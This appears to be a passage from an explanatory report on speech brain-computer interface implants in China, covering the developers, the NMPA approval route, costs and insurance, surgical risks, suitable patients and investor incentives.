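American speech implants are still experimental. Casey Harrell, who has used his implant at home for thousands of hours, is a trial participant (UC Davis Health, 2026). Chang Lab's *Speech Neuroprosthesis* describes UCSF's study as a feasibility trial, which is an early stage. When China approved NEO in March, Scientific American noted that no BCI was approved for commercial use in the United States. Ruberry (2026) writes in *China ramps up brain computer interface push* that China has approved a series of BCI devices this year, but mentions no speech implant among them.

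### What the companies are working on

| Developer | Purpose | Stage in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuracle | Grasping (NEO) | On sale | A later model for finer movement and speech |
| NeuCyber | Movement (Beinao-1) | Trial recruitment complete | Apply for registration in 2027 |
| StairMed | Movement | Registration trial fully enrolled | Apply for registration |
| NeuroXess | Hand movement | Registration trial under way, in special review | Finish the trial |
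| StairMed | Speech | One of four planned participants known to have an implant | Follow each person for 12 months |

The implants closest to the market all aim to restore movement. 钱 (2026) reports in *脑机接口临床准入门槛提高，划清“消费”与“医疗”界限* that NeuroXess began its registration trial at Huashan on 7 July 2026 and will use the results to apply for approval. The trial will provide safety data on the company's electrodes, but it tests arm function in people with neck injuries, so it will provide no evidence about Mandarin speech.

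China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) describes plans to pilot Beinao-1 in qualified top-tier hospitals across China in 2027. NeuCyber doesn't plan to apply for registration until that year, so some hospitals may still be using it as an experimental device. Beinao-2, its more advanced successor, places electrodes inside the cortex. It was being tested in large animals in June, and the company hoped to start testing it in people by the end of 2026.

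Neuracle's speech product is further from reaching patients. 财联社's *冲刺“脑机接口第一股”，博睿康科创板ipo拟融资25亿元* (2026) reports that the company plans to develop a second-generation implant, NEO-AURA, to decode fine movements and language, but gives no date for a human trial.

### From a hospital study to a product

A new implant normally goes through two kinds of human study before it can be sold. Early studies, such as StairMed's speech trial, test whether a device seems safe and works at all. A registration trial then tests a finished design in more people, and the company submits the results to the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), which regulates medical devices.

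Since 1 May 2026, hospitals have been able to start some early research more easily. According to Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use*, a hospital can study a "biomedical new technology" without prior government approval once its own scientific and ethics committees agree and it registers the study with the National Health Commission. But a company can't use this route to start selling an implant, because anything that qualifies as a medical device still needs NMPA approval. It is unclear how much early BCI research can use the new rules.

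On 30 June 2026, the NMPA set out how it classifies BCIs, with every implanted BCI in Class III, the highest-risk category. The regulator's definition of a medical BCI covers devices that decode brain signals in real time so that patients can interact with external equipment (Wang, 2026, *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices*). A speech implant that displays text as the patient tries to talk would fit this definition.

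Companies can sell BCI products for gaming or other non-medical uses without this approval, as long as they label the products "not for medical purposes" and make no medical claims. This exception doesn't cover speech implants, which are meant to restore a lost ability.

The company must run its Class III trials at top-tier hospitals, with ethics review and written consent, and cannot charge participants for trial costs. After approval, it must monitor side effects, track every device and be able to recall them. It must also renew the registration every five years.

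NeuroXess's hand implant is in a special review programme for innovative devices, which gives companies earlier advice and a faster review. Entry does not mean that the regulator has found the device safe or effective. NEO entered the same programme in August 2024 and received approval 19 months later.

The regulator assesses the whole system rather than the algorithm alone, according to China Briefing. In a speech implant, that would presumably include the language model, which can change what the patient appears to say. It is not clear whether a company would need new approval each time it switched to a newer LLM.

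The NMPA has also approved a standard, effective 1 September 2027, for the brain-signal datasets that AI-based BCIs use (新华网, *首个人工智能+脑机接口医疗器械标准发布*, 2026). The standard could improve the data used to build neural decoders. It does not seem to cover the text used to train language models, so it may do little to improve a model that handles names or dialect badly.

StairMed's speech trial gives a rough idea of how long this could take. Its first participant, Li, had surgery in September 2026, so her 12 months of follow-up will end in September 2027. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry lists December 2028 as the completion date for the whole trial. If StairMed entered special review right after Li's follow-up and then needed 19 months, like NEO, it would have approval in spring 2029. If it waited for the whole trial to finish, approval would come in mid-2030.

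Both dates are optimistic. StairMed would probably have to recruit many more people with severe speech loss, and the NMPA has no earlier speech implant to use as a model. But the regulator will already have safety data on the company's electrodes from its movement trial.

### What a patient might pay

China's national authorities define which procedures public hospitals can charge for, and provinces cap the prices. Qian (2025) reports in *China Sets Brain-Computer Interface Pricing Standards as Experts Warn of Hurdles Ahead* that the National Healthcare Security Administration created billing categories for implanting and removing invasive BCIs in March 2025. According to Sixth Tone, the first operation billed under the new scheme, at a hospital in Wuhan, cost 6,552 yuan, which research funding paid in full.

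*40万元临床应用！华山医院完成上市植入式脑机接口手部运动功能代偿系统首方* (张, 2026) puts the price of the NEO device at about 400,000 yuan, roughly 60 times the surgical fee in Wuhan.

Reports disagree about how much of the cost public insurance covers. The national insurance authority gave NEO a code within 48 hours of its approval, and Conventus Law treats this as the final step toward reimbursement. But 财联社 explains that NEO's entry in Shanghai's insurance catalogue only lets hospitals buy it and charge for it, and does not mean that public insurance pays. 张 writes that public insurance pays part of the cost and patients pay more than 300,000 yuan.

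The payment 张 describes may actually come from 沪惠保, a supplementary commercial policy for Shanghai residents. 金 (2026) reports in *脑机接口首张处方在上海开出，全球首例植入手术成功完成* that this policy covers NEO and that the city is still working out how public insurance should pay for it. Even by 张's figures, the patient pays at least three-quarters of the price.

No company has announced a price for a speech implant. Li's system could cost more than NEO because it uses two implants, and patients would also need training, follow-up and maintenance. Insurers may be slow to cover these costs. Deng argues in *China's Invasive Brain Chip Surgery Get Insurance Coverage for First Time* that they need long-term data on complications and reliability before they can price the risk properly.

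### What could go wrong after surgery

Brain surgery can cause infection and other complications. Implants can also move, and scar tissue can build up around them and weaken the signal, according to Scientific American. Electrodes inside the brain can also damage tissue or provoke an immune reaction, and they tend to have a shorter working life, according to 丁 (2026), in *上海开出脑机接口首张处方，花40万在大脑里装个“芯片”*. StairMed's soft threads may reduce these problems, but Li has the threads in two parts of her brain.

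Li said she recovered quickly and feels no discomfort. Inside BCI quotes Mao Ying, Huashan's president, as saying the trial has "preliminarily verified" the technology's safety and effectiveness. One person's results three months after surgery are little evidence for that claim. Even if all four participants avoid serious complications, the true risk of one could be as high as 53% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). StairMed has carried out 42 long-term implants, and if none caused a serious complication, the upper limit would be about 7%.

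It is also too early to know how long the implants will last. Yicai Global reports that about 120 people in China have lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month. A month is long enough for many surgical infections to appear, but not for doctors to learn whether the signal will fade over several years.

Beinao-1 has one of the longer records. In *China's Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026), Liu Qiyu reports more than 44 implants, which have run safely for a combined 170,000 hours. The longest has been in place for over 20 months. The total averages at most about 3,900 hours per implant, or just over five months of continuous operation. A young person who has had a brainstem stroke might need an implant for decades.

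Users will also have to keep recalibrating the decoder as their brain signals drift. Neuralink has cut this from about ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some users, according to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroXess Is Filing to Go Public* (2026). The source's example is cursor control, though, and a speech decoder has to separate many more signals. A severely paralysed user may also need a carer to put on the external equipment before each session.

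ALS makes this harder because the disease keeps progressing. As Li loses the movement she still has, her attempts to speak may produce weaker or different signals, and the team may have to retrain the decoder without any sound or visible movement to guide it. Harrell's long use of his implant shows that decoding can remain useful for someone with ALS, but the disease progresses differently from person to person.

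At a conference in Beijing on 21 November 2026, Luo Minmin, director of the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, Beijing, questioned how much implants help. Liu Qiyu quotes him asking "so what?" about controlling a cursor by thought, since people with severe paralysis may care more about standing, walking or basic bodily functions. Luo said companies need to show that implants can do things that voice commands and eye trackers can't. Liu adds that proving lasting benefit may be the industry's hardest challenge. Luo's criticism is more credible because it also applies to Beinao-1, which his institute developed with NeuCyber.

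Luo's objection is weaker against speech implants than against cursor control, because people who can't speak can't use voice commands, and eye tracking is slow. But no Chinese trial has yet shown that a speech implant still helps its user after a year. StairMed could test this by also giving each participant a good eye tracker and recording which device they choose for everyday conversation 12 months later.

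### Who could benefit?

The best candidates know what they want to say and have working speech areas in the brain, but can't control their speech muscles. This includes many people with ALS and people who can't speak after a brainstem stroke. Those who also struggle to use an eye tracker could benefit most.

A stroke survivor whose condition is stable may be easier to treat than someone with ALS. Yang Yi, a neurosurgeon who runs a BCI clinic at Tiantan Hospital in Beijing, told 丁 that suitable patients are usually 18 to 60, with good cognition, enough stamina for training and a condition that has been stable for more than six months. Many people with ALS could never meet the stability requirement. StairMed's speech trial is open to people aged 18 to 80 and has already accepted someone with ALS.

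Few of the people who ask about an implant get one. Yang's clinic has 30 appointments each Wednesday and is nearly always full, but only about 10% of visitors reach a detailed assessment. The hospital's current trial is for people with spinal cord injuries, and some visitors are unsuitable because they have had skull repairs or lost large areas of brain tissue. In July, a man who had trouble talking after a stroke asked Yang whether an implant could help. Yang told him that it would be excessive because he could still say his name clearly.

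Today's designs read only mouth and throat movements, so they are less likely to help people with aphasia, who struggle to find words because the language areas of their brains are damaged. 陈 reports that Huashan's team hopes to explore implants for aphasia, but the team has not described one. Chinese news reports can blur the difference between aphasia and other speech loss because 失语, the medical term for aphasia, can also refer to any loss of speech.

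If a person can still write sentences in some other way, such as by typing with their eyes or pointing to letters, their language is probably intact and they have trouble only with producing speech. If they can't, doctors would need to check whether the cause is aphasia, poor eyesight or something else.

People with ALS also have to decide when to have surgery. If they have it early, they can discuss the risks more easily, and the team can train the decoder while they can still make some recognisable sounds. But they take on those risks while other people can still understand them. Waiting avoids unnecessary surgery, but weaker breathing muscles can make a general anaesthetic more dangerous. Li had her operation when her husband could understand only about a fifth of what she said, though one case can't show whether that was the best time.

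### Why companies want good news now

The companies behind these implants are seeking money from investors while they announce their results. NeuroXess raised 700 million yuan in October 2026. Chinese outlets reported on 16 November that it had filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, according to the investment blog Nexithon. StairMed announced Li's results on 26 November. It has raised 2.6 billion yuan and begun formal preparations to list, according to Inside BCI.

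Neuracle applied in June to raise 2.5 billion yuan through a listing in Shanghai. Yicai Global reports that investors had put 9.5 billion yuan into the Chinese BCI industry in 2026 by mid-September, nearly four times the total for all of 2025.

The results may still be accurate, but a company that needs investors has a reason to publicise its fastest speed or its best patient before a paper is ready. It can also make a procedural step sound like a medical success. "Fast-track approval", for example, may mean only that a device has entered special review.

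Production plans can also be misleading. Qi reports that NeuroXess is planning a factory that could deliver tens of thousands of sets a year, but the company has no approved implant. Neuracle has an approved implant and can make 500 invasive devices a year. At about 400,000 yuan each, its 14 commercial implants would be worth 5.6 million yuan, around 5% of the company's 2025 revenue. 财联社 reports that Neuracle lost 230 million yuan that year and that its main business income came entirely from non-invasive products.

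After surgery, patients depend on the implant's maker for software updates, repairs and help with recalibration, and could lose their voices again if the company went out of business. Before joining a trial, they could ask who would maintain the system in that case and who would pay to remove it.
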